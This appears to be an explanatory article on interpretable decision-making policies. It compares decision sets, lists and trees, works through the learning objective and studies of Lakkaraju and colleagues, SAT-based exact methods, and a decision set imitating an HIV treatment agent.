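# Interpretable policies for sequential decisions: what decision sets offer and what they cost in performance

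## Sequential decisions and what makes a policy interpretable

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation a decision-maker can face. A hospital's protocol for high blood pressure is a policy, and so is the neural network that steers a simulated robot. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, mostly produces policies that nobody can read, because they use thousands or millions of numbers to turn a description of a situation into an action. Research on interpretable policies aims to find policies that people can read and check and that still perform well. One such form is the decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules in which each rule makes sense on its own. How much worse a readable policy performs depends on the problem, how long the rules may be, and the algorithm used to find them.

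### A treatment problem as a Markov decision process

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

In a crude example with invented numbers, a patient is well, living after a stroke, or dead. Each year, while the patient is well, the doctor either waits or prescribes a drug. A year spent well counts as 1 quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and a year after a stroke counts as 0.7. The drug lowers a well patient's yearly chance of a stroke from 5% to 2%, but its side effects take 0.02 QALYs off each well year on the drug. After a stroke, the patient has a 10% chance of dying each year, and the doctor has no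 more decisions to make. The example ignores every other cause of death.

The return is the total reward, usually discounted: next year's reward counts γ times as much as this year's, the reward after that γ² times, and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the average runs over the starting state and the random course of the patient's health. A common choice in medicine is γ = 0.97, the value that Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, use for a much fuller model, with ten health conditions and 196 possible drug combinations.

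The crude version can be solved by hand. Let S be the expected return from the first year after a stroke. Then S = 0.7 + 0.97 × 0.9 × S, which gives about 5.5. For a well patient whose doctor always waits, the return W satisfies W = 1 + 0.97 × (0.95W + 0.05S), which gives about 16.1. If the doctor always prescribes, W = 0.98 + 0.97 × (0.98W + 0.02S), which gives about 22.0. Always prescribing therefore yields almost six more discounted QALYs than always waiting, even though it is the worse choice when each year is considered alone (0.98 against 1).

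Sequential decisions differ from single predictions because each action in an MDP changes the states that come later. When a classifier predicts strokes, its prediction for one patient doesn't affect which patient comes next. *Optimal treatment recommendations for diabetes patients using the Markov decision process* describes diabetes care as a chain of interrelated decisions, with the patient's state changing in response to each treatment.

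This affects learning as well as scoring. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, note that the usual methods for finding the best classification tree assume a fixed training set of independent samples. Sequential problems have no such set, because the policy determines which states occur and how often. Ignoring this can cause serious harm, as in a case that Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells from earlier work. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction matched the records, in which these patients died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but using it for triage would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low.

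### One policy, three formats

Suppose the doctor now knows four things about each patient: whether they tolerate the drug, have had a stroke, have high blood pressure, and are 60 or over. The policy is to treat patients who tolerate the drug if they have had a stroke, or if they are 60 or over with high blood pressure. As a decision set:

- If the patient tolerates the drug and has had a stroke, treat.
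- If the patient tolerates the drug, has high blood pressure and is 60 or over, treat.
- Default: wait.

As a decision list, an ordered chain in which each rule applies only if all earlier ones fail:

1. If the patient does not tolerate the drug, wait.
2. Else if the patient has had a stroke, treat.
3. Else if the patient has high blood pressure and is 60 or over, treat.
4. Else wait.

As a decision tree, a branching series of tests:

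- Tolerates the drug?
  - No: wait.
  - Yes: past stroke?
    - Yes: treat.
    - No: high blood pressure?
      - No: wait.
      - Yes: 60 or over?
        - Yes: treat.
        - No: wait.

All three give the same action for each of the sixteen possible patients. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) point out in *Interpretable Decision Sets* that, in general, sets, lists and trees can express the same decision boundaries. The three forms differ in how much a reader has to keep in mind.

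In the decision set, a reader can take either rule alone and it is true as it stands, but the rules can clash. By Lakkaraju and colleagues' definition, a case that satisfies exactly one rule gets that rule's outcome, a case that satisfies none gets the default, and a case that satisfies several goes to a tie-breaking function. A 70-year-old stroke survivor with high blood pressure satisfies both rules above, but they agree on the outcome. If the stroke rule were shortened to "if past stroke, treat" and a new rule added, "if the drug is not tolerated, wait", a stroke survivor who cannot tolerate the drug would match both, and the tie-breaker would decide the outcome. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' classification experiments, the default or the tie-breaker decided 14% to 22% of cases, so someone who had read only the rules would be missing a fair part of the model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev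 (2023) observe in *No silver bullet* that rules that never clash on the training data can still clash on a new case. This is awkward for a policy, which needs an action in every state, including unusual states that its own earlier actions led to.

The decision list has no clashes, but its rules cannot be read on their own. Rule 3 does not apply to everyone over 60 with high blood pressure, because rule 1 has already caught the patients who cannot tolerate the drug. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore hold that a reader must add the negation of every earlier rule. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev negate only the earlier rules with a different outcome (here, rule 1). They then construct short lists where even this method yields unnecessary conditions, and where finding the true minimal reason requires looking at the rules *below* the one that fired.

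In exchange, lists can be compact. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) gives the smallest list and the smallest set that classify every item in an eight-item dataset correctly. Counting every condition and every outcome, the list has size 7 and the set has size 11, though the paper's sets have no default rule, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Lists compare less well when someone wants to know why the model gave a particular answer, because the explanation has to include the order of the rules as well as the rule that fired, which would be the whole explanation in a set.

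A tree has no gaps or overlaps, and each patient follows one path, but that path can contain tests that made no difference. For example, a 65-year-old who tolerates the drug, has high blood pressure and has never had a stroke reaches "treat" by a path that includes the absence of a stroke, yet the doctor would have treated this patient with a stroke as well. The second rule of the decision set gives the shorter reason directly. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev work through a tree for tic-tac-toe in which a path tests five features when two suffice. They also cite a proof that a path can test every feature when one alone determines the answer.

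### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

Which format is most readable depends on what the reader is trying to do. Lipton's strictest test of a transparent model, simulatability, is whether a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single output.

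A decision tree can be easy to follow for one patient but hard to understand as a whole. A full tree of depth 3 has 7 tests, and each patient goes through 3 of them. At depth 10 there are 1,023 tests, but each patient still goes through only 10. A nurse could work through the larger tree by hand for one patient but would struggle to say what the policy does in general. A decision set makes the whole policy easier to study because its rules can be read one at a time, in any order. But to be certain of a single action, the reader has to check every rule in case another one also applies, which is trivial with two rules and tedious with fifty.

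Rules are not automatically readable in either sense. Lipton argues that unwieldy rule lists and deep trees could be less transparent than a compact neural network, so any claim that a policy is interpretable should state the policy's size. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures both senses. It rewrites each policy as plain step-by-step code, then measures the time a computer takes to produce one action and the policy's size in bytes. These measurements are only proxies for human effort.

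"Interpretable" also has a looser sense that has little to do with length. In the hypertension model of Garcia and colleagues, the optimal plan for a 45-year-old with mildly raised blood pressure is, in the last year of the plan, one common blood-pressure drug if the patient has had no heart attack or stroke, and no drug otherwise. This is easy to understand, but many doctors would balk at it because it treats the sicker patient less. The likely reason is that, in the model, the drug's benefit after such an event is smaller than the harm from its side effects. Garcia and colleagues therefore consider only monotone policies, in which treatment never gets weaker as the patient's condition gets worse. This constraint limits what the policy may do, whereas a cap on the number of rules limits its length.

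### Which model acts

A policy is interpretable by design when its readable form, such as a rule set, chooses the action. In a post-hoc explanation, a second, readable model describes a neural network after training, while the network continues to choose the actions. The description may be wrong in places, so even a short, clear rule set can be an unreliable guide to an agent's behaviour if another model makes the decisions.

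A very common practice falls between these. Engineers train a network, fit a small tree or rule set to copy its actions (imitation learning), and then use the tree or rule set in place of the network. Researchers disagree on how to classify this. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists it among the ways to get intrinsic interpretability, alongside learning policies directly from reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates policies learned in readable form from "surrogate models" that imitate an opaque policy, whether or not the surrogate ever replaces that policy.

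The useful question seems to be which model chooses the actions. If a tree names the same action as the network in 90% of states and is used only as an explanation, it misdescribes the network in the other 10%, but the return doesn't change. If the tree replaces the network, it describes the acting policy perfectly, but the actions on which it differs from the network are now carried out, and they may be harmless or disastrous. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) raises this problem about earlier work that fits trees to optimal policies, since nothing guarantees that the tree performs as well as the policy it came from. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) argues for skipping the network altogether, because an algorithm that learns the readable policy from reward can at least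 reach the best policy of that form.

Saulières's survey suggests that there is little evidence on rules. Of 54 works that learn a readable policy directly, 12 use rules of some kind and 10 use decision trees. Of 34 works that imitate an opaque policy, 17 use trees and 2 use rules. Decision sets make up only a fraction of the rule-based works, so conclusions about them as policies must rely largely on results for trees and lists.

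### Three meanings of accuracy

Papers in this area use "accuracy" for at least three quantities. For a classifier, it is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the true label. For a student or an explanation, it usually means agreement, the share of states in which the student or explanation names the same action as the original policy. Neither of these measures the return, which a policy is meant to maximize.

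Most sequential problems have no direct counterpart to correct classification, because the records show what somebody did and what happened next, but not what the right action was. Agreement is easy to compute, but it weighs states by how often they appear in the comparison and does not account for how much a mistake reduces the return. A student can lose most of the return by erring in a single state that every patient passes through, but loses nothing by erring in thirty states that no patient ever reaches.

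The 45-year-old in the hypertension study is a real example of low agreement with almost no loss. The model has six living states for this patient in the final year. The optimal policy prescribes the drug in one of them and the monotone policy prescribes it in all six, yet the patient loses less than 0.0001 QALYs under the monotone policy. Part of the reason must be that the patient starts out healthy and will probably never reach the other five states. Vos and Verwer report a harmful version of the same effect, in which a small tree trained by imitation uses some of its few branches to copy the expert in states the tree itself never reaches.

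### Splitting the loss

Suppose a readable policy earns less than the best policy anyone could write. There are two possible culprits. Let π\* be the best policy of any form, π_R the best policy within the chosen readable form and size, and π̂ the policy that the algorithm actually found. Then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − J(π_R)] + [J(π_R) − J(π̂)].

The left-hand side is the total loss. The first bracket is the price of interpretability, which Garcia and colleagues define the same way for MDPs, and the second is the training gap. If the three returns are 100, 97 and 85, the total loss is 15, of which 3 is the price of interpretability and 12 is the training gap. A better algorithm could recover those 12 points without adding any conditions to the rules, but someone who saw only the 100 and the 85 might blame the rules for the loss.

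Neither bracket can be negative, since narrowing the choice of policies never raises the best available return. Published comparisons sometimes show a readable policy beating a black box, which is possible because the black box is typically a trained network and may be far from π\*.

Finding π_R is hard because it requires an exact search over all policies of the readable form, which is practical only for fairly small problems. Garcia and colleagues did this for monotone policies with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that can prove that no better solution exists. Across data representing 66.5 million American adults, the best monotone policy yielded 15.55 fewer QALYs per 100,000 patients than the optimal policy over the ten-year plan, while following the current clinical guidelines yielded 3,262 fewer. These results come from their own simulation model and concern monotone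 policies rather than decision sets.

A performance loss like this holds only for a given population of starting states. An unrestricted optimal policy is optimal wherever the patient begins, because the doctor can pick the best action in each state without changing the action in any other. A readable policy applies one rule to many states, so a change that helps in one may hurt in another. The best readable policy therefore depends on how often each state occurs. In a check on a smaller sample, Garcia and colleagues spread the starting weight evenly over all states instead of putting it on healthy patients, and the loss for monotone policies rose from about 18 to about 129 QALYs per 100,000.

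Researchers expect different results from these measurements. Lakkaraju and colleagues call interpretability and accuracy "generally two competing objectives", so they would usually expect some loss. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that the trade-off is *necessary*, and says this belief leads many researchers to give up on interpretable models without trying to build one. Her examples are single predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again or where a city's power grid will fail, so they don't show how interpretability affects the return when each decision changes the next state.

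## Decision sets for bail, school and medical predictions

Decision sets date from the early 1990s, but much of the current interest in them comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues, who in 2016 made short, clear rules part of what the learning algorithm maximizes. They tested the method on three datasets. The first covers 86,152 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The model predicts whether each defendant missed a court date, committed a non-violent crime, committed a violent crime or did none of these. The second covers 21,713 school students, and the model predicts from their records in grades 6 to 8 whether they will graduate on time, graduate late or drop out. The third covers 150,743 patients, each with one of six diseases. In all three tasks the model makes a single prediction about each person.

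### From records to candidate rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues define an itemset as one or more conditions joined by "and", such as "smoker and aged 60 or over", and a rule as an itemset paired with a class. The user chooses the default class and the tie-breaker. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the most common class in the training data as the default, and they break ties with the matching rule that has the highest F1 score on that data. A rule has a high F1 score only if it is usually right when it applies and covers most members of its class.

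The learning algorithm chooses from a fixed pool of candidate rules. To build the pool, Lakkaraju and colleagues use Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations of conditions that often occur together. They keep each combination that holds in at least 1% of the records and pair it with every class. The 1% threshold keeps the pool manageable but excludes rules for rare situations. In the medical data, a combination must hold for about 1,500 patients to appear in any rule.

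### Seven terms and ten records

The algorithm then learns a decision set by choosing a subset of the pool. Lakkaraju and colleagues score each subset with a weighted sum of seven terms: four about conciseness and overlap, one about rare classes and two about accuracy.

An invented example shows how the terms interact. Of ten records, 1 to 4 and 8 belong to class A and the rest to class B. There are three candidate rules:

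- r1 predicts A, has one condition and covers records 1 to 4.
- r2 predicts B, has two conditions and covers records 5 to 8, so it is wrong about record 8.
- r3 predicts B, has three conditions and covers records 8 to 10, so it is wrong about record 8 too.

In the table, N is the number of records (10), M the number of itemsets (3) and L the number of conditions in the longest rule (3). The large constants keep the terms positive.

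| Term | Formula | r1 and r2 | r1, r2 and r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: few rules | M − number of rules | 1 | 0 |
| f₂: short rules | L·M − total number of conditions | 6 | 3 |
| f₃: little overlap between rules for the same class | N·M² − records shared, summed over pairs | 90 | 89 |
| f₄: little overlap between rules for different classes | N·M² − records shared, summed over pairs | 90 | 90 |
| f₅: a rule for every class | number of classes with a rule | 2 | 2 |
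| f₆: precision | N·M − records wrongly covered, summed over rules | 29 | 28 |
| f₇: recall | records that at least one rule covers correctly | 7 | 9 |
| Total with every weight at 1 | | 225 | 221 |

Adding r3 loses 6 points: 1 for an extra rule, 3 for its conditions, 1 for overlapping with r2 on record 8 and 1 for misclassifying that record. It gains 2 points, for records 9 and 10. With the other weights at 1, r3 is therefore selected only if recall has a weight above 3. These figures count only overlap between different rules. The printed formula also counts each rule's overlap with itself, which is probably a mistake, since another overlap measure in the same paper divides by the number of pairs of different rules.

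Without r3, records 9 and 10 get the default class. The classes are tied at five records each, so the default could be either. If it is B, both records are already classified correctly and adding r3 would not change any prediction. The recall term still counts them as missed, because the objective scores only the rules, not the default.

The outcome depends heavily on the weights. With all of them at 1, r1 alone also scores 225, so r2 is barely worth including. Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned the weights on 5% of the records, changing one at a time. They looked for the best predictions among sets that met limits such as at most 15 rules and at most 15% of records uncovered. Setting the weights by hand is hard because the seven terms have very different scales, as Filip and Kliegr (2019) note in *PyIDS*, a rewrite of the method's software.

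### Smooth local search and its guarantee

A pool of n candidate rules has 2ⁿ subsets, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. If recall gets a large weight, the number of rules a small one and everything else zero, the task is to cover all the records with as few rules as possible, which is the classic NP-hard set cover problem.

The objective does have one helpful property, submodularity, which means that adding a rule to a set never raises the score by more than adding the same rule to a subset of that set. In the example, adding r3 changes the score by −2 if the set is empty, by −2 if it contains only r1, and by −4 if it contains r1 and r2. The objective is also non-monotone, meaning that adding a rule can lower the score.

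For functions like this, Lakkaraju and colleagues use an algorithm called smooth local search. It keeps a working set of rules, A, which starts empty. To estimate how much each candidate rule raises the score on average, it draws many random sets, including each rule in A with probability 2/3 and every other candidate with probability 1/3. It then adds a candidate with a clearly positive effect to A, or removes one with a clearly negative effect, and repeats the process. When there is nothing left to change, it returns one more random set that favors A. A second run returns every candidate outside A instead. The algorithm keeps the better of the two results, which on average scores at least about 2/5 of the best possible.

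This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because the constants make up most of the score. In the ten-record example, the eight possible sets score between 218 and 225, and the empty set scores 222. The guaranteed minimum is two-fifths of 225, or 90, so all eight sets meet it. Adding candidates makes this worse, because the constants grow with M² while recall adds at most N. The guarantee would be meaningful only if the weights on the overlap terms were very small.

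The final random draw is also odd for a method meant to produce short models. If A ended up containing only r1 and r2, the first run would return exactly those two rules with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. With 900 candidates, it would return at least 300 rules on average. The published medical set has 12 rules, and it is hard to see how this step produced them unless the pool was tiny. Filip and Kliegr found that repeated runs can return quite different sets, and their software also offers a non-random version of the search.

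### Accuracy and the cost of brevity

Lakkaraju and colleagues measure predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the classes. For each class, AUC is the chance that the model scores a random member above a random non-member. On the scale below, guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

| Model | Bail | School | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision set (Lakkaraju and colleagues) | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
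| Bayesian decision list | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |
| CBA, a list built from mined rules | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 |
| CN2, an older rule learner | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Gradient boosting, 50 trees | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |

The decision set scores 1.5 points lower than the best model on the bail data, 2.1 lower on the school data and 3.6 lower on the medical records. Using significance tests, Lakkaraju and colleagues found it comparable with CBA, CN2 and the decision tree on the bail and school data, and slightly worse on the medical records.

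The best medical model comes from CN2, which Lakkaraju and colleagues also treat as a decision-set learner. Since CN2's rules are also unordered, the lack of order can't explain the 3.6-point gap. The length of the rules could, because CN2's model has 38 rules with an average of 9.8 conditions, while theirs has 12 rules with an average of 3.2. Having few rules may also lower AUC slightly. A person's score depends on the precision of the rule that decided the case, so a dozen rules can produce only about a dozen different scores for ranking people.

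Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the effect of length by removing parts of the objective one at a time and learning the medical set again.

| Objective | AUC | Conditions per rule | Rules | Overlap | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.19 | 3.17 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Without conciseness (f₁, f₂) | 63.64 | 6.88 | 14 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Without overlap (f₃, f₄) | 61.02 | 3.54 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
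| Without class coverage (f₅) | 59.28 | 3.09 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Without precision (f₆) | 51.26 | 3.19 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Without recall (f₇) | 53.38 | 3.18 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Removing the conciseness terms raises AUC by about 2.5 points, which is two-thirds of the gap to CN2, and roughly doubles the length of the rules. With these longer rules, the decision set outperforms the decision tree and comes within 0.3 points of the random forest. Discouraging overlap does not seem to have reduced AUC, which is slightly lower without the overlap terms.

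This is only one dataset, though, and a randomized, approximate search produced both sets. Some of the 2.5 points could come from the search doing worse when the objective has more to balance, rather than from keeping the rules short.

### Forty-seven students

Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a Stanford data-mining course to test whether people understand decision sets. Each student saw either the medical decision set or a Bayesian decision list learned from the same records. The students answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be certain of a disease. They also wrote two descriptions of the patients who, according to the rules, have a given disease.

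Students with the decision set got 81% of the descriptions right, against 17% for those with the list. They also got 97% of the true-or-false questions right, against 82%. They were faster too, taking 28 seconds per true-or-false question against 36, and 113 seconds per correct description against 397.

Students in both groups usually described a disease as a collection of unconnected conditions. That suits a decision set, but a rule in a decision list applies only if the earlier rules fail, and students with the list often left this out. People may read rules as independent whether or not they are, which would be a good reason to give them independent rules.

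Still, the two models in the study differed in more than their format. The list had rules for only four of the six diseases. Its rules were also longer, averaging 8.5 conditions against the decision set's 3.2, if each rule's length includes the conditions of earlier rules. A cleaner test would give people the same model written both ways. The participants already knew how if-then-else statements work, and judges or nurses might do better or worse. The list's time per correct description is also based on very few answers, because 17% is only about eight descriptions if the students were split evenly between the formats.

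### When the rules don't settle the case

A medical example from Lakkaraju and colleagues shows how conflicting rules can mislead someone who reads each rule on its own. One rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. Another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body mass index above that threshold satisfies both. The tie-breaker then compares the rules' F1 scores, which are not printed beside them.

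A student asked whether such a patient's age, smoking and respiratory illness are enough to be sure of lung cancer would naturally say yes after reading the first rule, but the model might predict diabetes. The marking guideline that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe for the written answers requires all the rules about a disease and doesn't mention the tie-breaker. If they marked the true-or-false questions the same way, the 97% partly measures how well students understood the rules on their own, without the tie-breaker.

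Exactly one rule applied in 78% to 86% of cases, and that rule was the whole explanation. The default or the tie-breaker decided the rest. The medical decision set had no matching rule for 13% of patients, so the tie-breaker decided at most about 9% of all patients. Some of those ties were harmless because the matching rules agreed. The uncovered patients are the bigger problem for a reader, since the only reason for their prediction is that no rule applied.

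The tie-breaker also makes the decision set more like a list than it looks. To make predictions, Filip and Kliegr sort the rules by F1 score and apply the first one that matches, using the default if none do. This procedure follows Lakkaraju and colleagues' description exactly, and it is a decision list. The order matters unless all the rules that match a case agree. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) describes the ideal as a set of disjoint rules, in which no case can match more than one.

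### Reruns by other researchers

Outsiders can't check the AUC table directly because, as Filip and Kliegr report, the three datasets are not public and the released code has no function for making predictions. Their own version, using the deterministic search, produced the same rules as the original on a small dataset of Titanic passengers. It was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original but still could not handle some larger datasets. Lakkaraju and colleagues had reported learning from hundreds of thousands of records in a few minutes, and Filip and Kliegr could not explain the difference.

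*Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) similarly reports that the original code was impractical with more than 1,000 candidate rules. On datasets with small enough pools, its accuracy was not competitive with other rule learners in most cases, even though the researchers chose its weights by looking at the test results. The comparison is a little unfair, because they kept the pools small by requiring each combination to hold in at least 5% of records, which may have excluded better rules.

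There is some evidence that part of the loss comes from the search failing to find better rules. *QCBA* (2017) describes a procedure that adjusts and prunes rules after learning. Applied to decision sets from a reimplementation of the method, it made them 78% smaller and improved accuracy by 4% on average.

The most worrying rerun found that the rules covered few cases. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) ran the original code on 12 datasets, taking the candidate rules from boosted decision trees. Average accuracy was 82%, but the rules covered only 35% of test cases. On the Adult census dataset, they covered 6%, yet accuracy was still 81%. The default prediction, used when no rule applies, must therefore have been right for at least 75% of all the people in the test, so the rules explain very few of that model's predictions.

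This isn't a necessary feature of decision sets. From the same candidate rules, Antony and colleagues' algorithm learned sets of about the same size that covered 97% of cases with 85% accuracy, roughly matching the accuracy of a random forest. Their algorithm maximizes coverage directly, while the objective of Lakkaraju and colleagues has no term for coverage apart from recall. Lakkaraju and colleagues limited uncovered records to 15% during tuning, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. However, Antony and colleagues achieve their coverage by allowing one rule to share 40% to 80% of its cases with another, depending on the setting. They don't report how much the rules overlap, so the tie-breaker may be deciding many of the cases that the default decided before.

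### Proving that no smaller set exists

Unlike an approximate search, an exact method can prove, for small problems, that no better decision set exists. It turns the question "is there a decision set of size N that classifies all these records correctly?" into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. *A SAT-Based Approach to Learn Explainable Decision Sets* used this method to look for the fewest rules, after criticizing earlier methods for overlap, long explanations, inaccuracy and slowness.

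Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, minimize the total number of conditions and outcomes rather than the number of rules. They argue that three rules with 100 conditions each are probably harder to understand than five with 20 each. Their formula places the rules one after another in N slots, each of which holds a condition or the outcome that ends a rule. Other variables track which records still satisfy the current rule at each slot. Every record must satisfy at least one rule and belong to the class predicted by each rule it satisfies.

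The solver looks for a decision set of size N = 1, then 2, and so on, until it finds one that fits the records. In one example with eight records and four yes-or-no features, it fails up to size 6 and succeeds at size 7 with three rules: if L, then not H; if C, then not H; if neither L nor C, then H. This is provably the smallest decision set that fits the records, because the solver has ruled out every smaller size.

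The method scales poorly because its formula grows with N times the number of records times the number of features. In *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021) gave it 30 minutes on each of 1,065 benchmark problems, and it solved 351. Their own method solved 800. It first lists individual rules that cover at least one record of their class and none of any other, skipping rules that add nothing to one already found. Skipping them cuts the average list from about 19,600 rules to 564. A second program then picks the smallest selection that covers every record. This is set cover again, but solved exactly.

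Like Lakkaraju and colleagues' procedure, the two-stage method mines rules and then chooses among them, but it requires the chosen rules to fit the data perfectly. The researchers therefore first remove records that contradict each other. They leave overlap for later work. A perfect fit makes little sense for data like the bail records, where the best model reaches an AUC of only 71. Defendants with very similar records evidently behaved differently, so rules that fit all of them would probably capture many chance patterns.

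The sparse version of decision sets in Yu and colleagues' work allows errors and adds a fixed penalty for each condition and outcome. At the highest penalty, the average size of a decision set is about 4, compared with 35 for RIPPER, a fast heuristic rule learner. On the problems that every method could solve, the sparse sets had a test accuracy of 67%, compared with 81% for RIPPER and 86% for sets that fit the training data perfectly. A better search would not close this gap, because the solver already finds the best set for the given penalty. On more than 400 problems, that set predicted the same outcome for everybody, so it was as short as possible but explained nothing.

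CN2 had the lowest accuracy in that comparison, 44%, although it had the best AUC on the medical data in Lakkaraju and colleagues' tests. Scoring probably explains much of the difference. Yu and colleagues count a case as wrong if any matching rule predicts the wrong class, even if another is right, so no tie-breaker resolves conflicts between CN2's overlapping rules.

Exact learning also lets researchers compare the best sets with the best lists. In their work on lists, Yu and colleagues counted how many conditions and outcomes a person needs to explain one prediction. For models that fit the training data perfectly, the average was 3.3 for sets and 7.0 for lists, although the lists were smaller overall. For sparse models, it was 3.4 for sets and 2.1 for lists, with similar accuracy. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues count the whole set as the explanation when none of its rules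 apply, which should happen more often when the set is allowed to make mistakes. The usual claim that sets give shorter explanations therefore depends on how much of the data the rules cover.

Exact methods have made more progress with trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that optimal decision trees have received the most sustained attention among the sparse, readable models that such methods can train. It also describes a large-scale rule learner from 2025 that adds up the contributions of many rules, so no single rule explains a prediction. The learner finds new rules with a heuristic because the exact step is NP-hard.

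The solvers can't test whether people find smaller sets easier to understand. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT*, accept that interpretability is subjective and measure succinctness instead. The Stanford study doesn't show whether smaller sets are easier to understand either, because its decision set had both the simpler format and the shorter rules. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to show people short and long versions of the same kind of model, such as the medical sets learned with and without the conciseness terms.

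### From predictions to decisions

A bail policy needs more than good predictions. Lakkaraju and colleagues' records include only defendants whom a court released, so they lack outcomes for people who stayed in jail. A judge also can't tell from a rule that predicts a missed court date whether to detain the defendant, send a reminder or do nothing, and each of these choices could change what the defendant does next.

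The objective would need changes too. Its precision and recall terms count every mistake equally. A default that is wrong for a few rare patients barely affects AUC, but a treatment policy might keep applying it to the same patient month after month. The terms also require a correct answer for every record, and sequential problems usually lack these labels. Researchers can get them by copying the actions of an existing policy, as they did with an agent that treats simulated HIV patients.

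## A decision set that imitates an HIV treatment agent

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare with Decision Sets*, Randle, Luu Nhat and Stern trained a decision set to copy an agent that gives two drugs to simulated HIV patients. As far as they knew, they were the first to use decision sets to interpret a reinforcement-learning policy. Their undated student study is small, with one toy problem, one medical simulator and ten test runs per model, and they did not test whether people understand the rules. Still, they let the decision set choose the treatments and measured the return, which was unnecessary in earlier work that used decision sets as classifiers.

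### The simulated patient

HIV drugs suppress the virus, but years of use cause side effects and resistant strains. One idea is to cycle patients on and off the drugs so that their immune systems learn to control the virus alone. Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006), in *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, looked for such schedules in the simulator that Randle and colleagues later used. The simulator tracks six quantities: healthy and infected cells of two types (CD4 T cells and macrophages), free virus, and the killer T cells that attack infected cells. There are two drugs, and every five days the agent chooses whether to give both, either one alone, or neither. An episode lasts 1,000 days, or 200 decisions.

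In Ernst and colleagues' version, the reward for each decision is

1,000 × E − 0.1 × V − drug costs,

where E is the number of killer T cells per millilitre and V the number of virus particles. One drug costs 9,800 and the other 180, to account for side effects.

Without drugs, an infected patient settles into one of two stable states. In the sick state, V is 63,919 and E is 24, so the reward per decision is about 17,600. In the healthy state, V is 415 and E is 353,108, so the reward is about 353 million, 20,000 times as much. The return therefore mostly measures whether the patient reaches the healthy state, and how soon. Relatively few starting points lead to the healthy state without treatment.

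Ernst and colleagues trained their agent with fitted Q iteration, which estimates each action's Q-value, the return from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The first round fits a model to the immediate reward alone. Each later round adds the discounted best prediction for the next state to the immediate reward and fits a new model to the totals. They ran 400 rounds on records from 300 simulated patients. Their model averaged 50 randomized decision trees (Extra-Trees), grown until nearly every one of the 60,000 training samples could have its own leaf. With up to 3 million leaves, the model was too large for anyone to follow the policy by reading it. But the agent's behaviour was simple: it treated a sick patient for about 380 days, with some breaks, and then stopped both drugs for good.

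Randle and colleagues trained an expert of the same type. Its reward was about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ per episode, equal to the reward from 79 decisions in the healthy state.

Readable rules for this simulator might still be useless in a clinic. Ernst and colleagues pointed out that laboratories at the time could not tell infected cells of these types from healthy ones, so a doctor could not have applied any rule that mentions infected cells.

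### From measurements to rules

Randle and colleagues recorded 150 of the expert's episodes, which gave 30,000 state-action pairs. Decision-set learning needs yes-or-no conditions, so they divided each measurement's range into 30 equal-width bins and made each bin a condition. They then mined candidate rules and chose among them with the seven-term objective and smooth local search of Lakkaraju and colleagues. Ties go to the rule with the highest accuracy on the training data, and the default action is the most common one in that data.

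That default is risky here. The last 124 of the 200 decisions in Ernst and colleagues' schedule are "no drugs", so "no drugs" is probably the most common action in records of a similar expert. That action suits a patient who has recovered, but it would leave a sick patient in an unusual state untreated.

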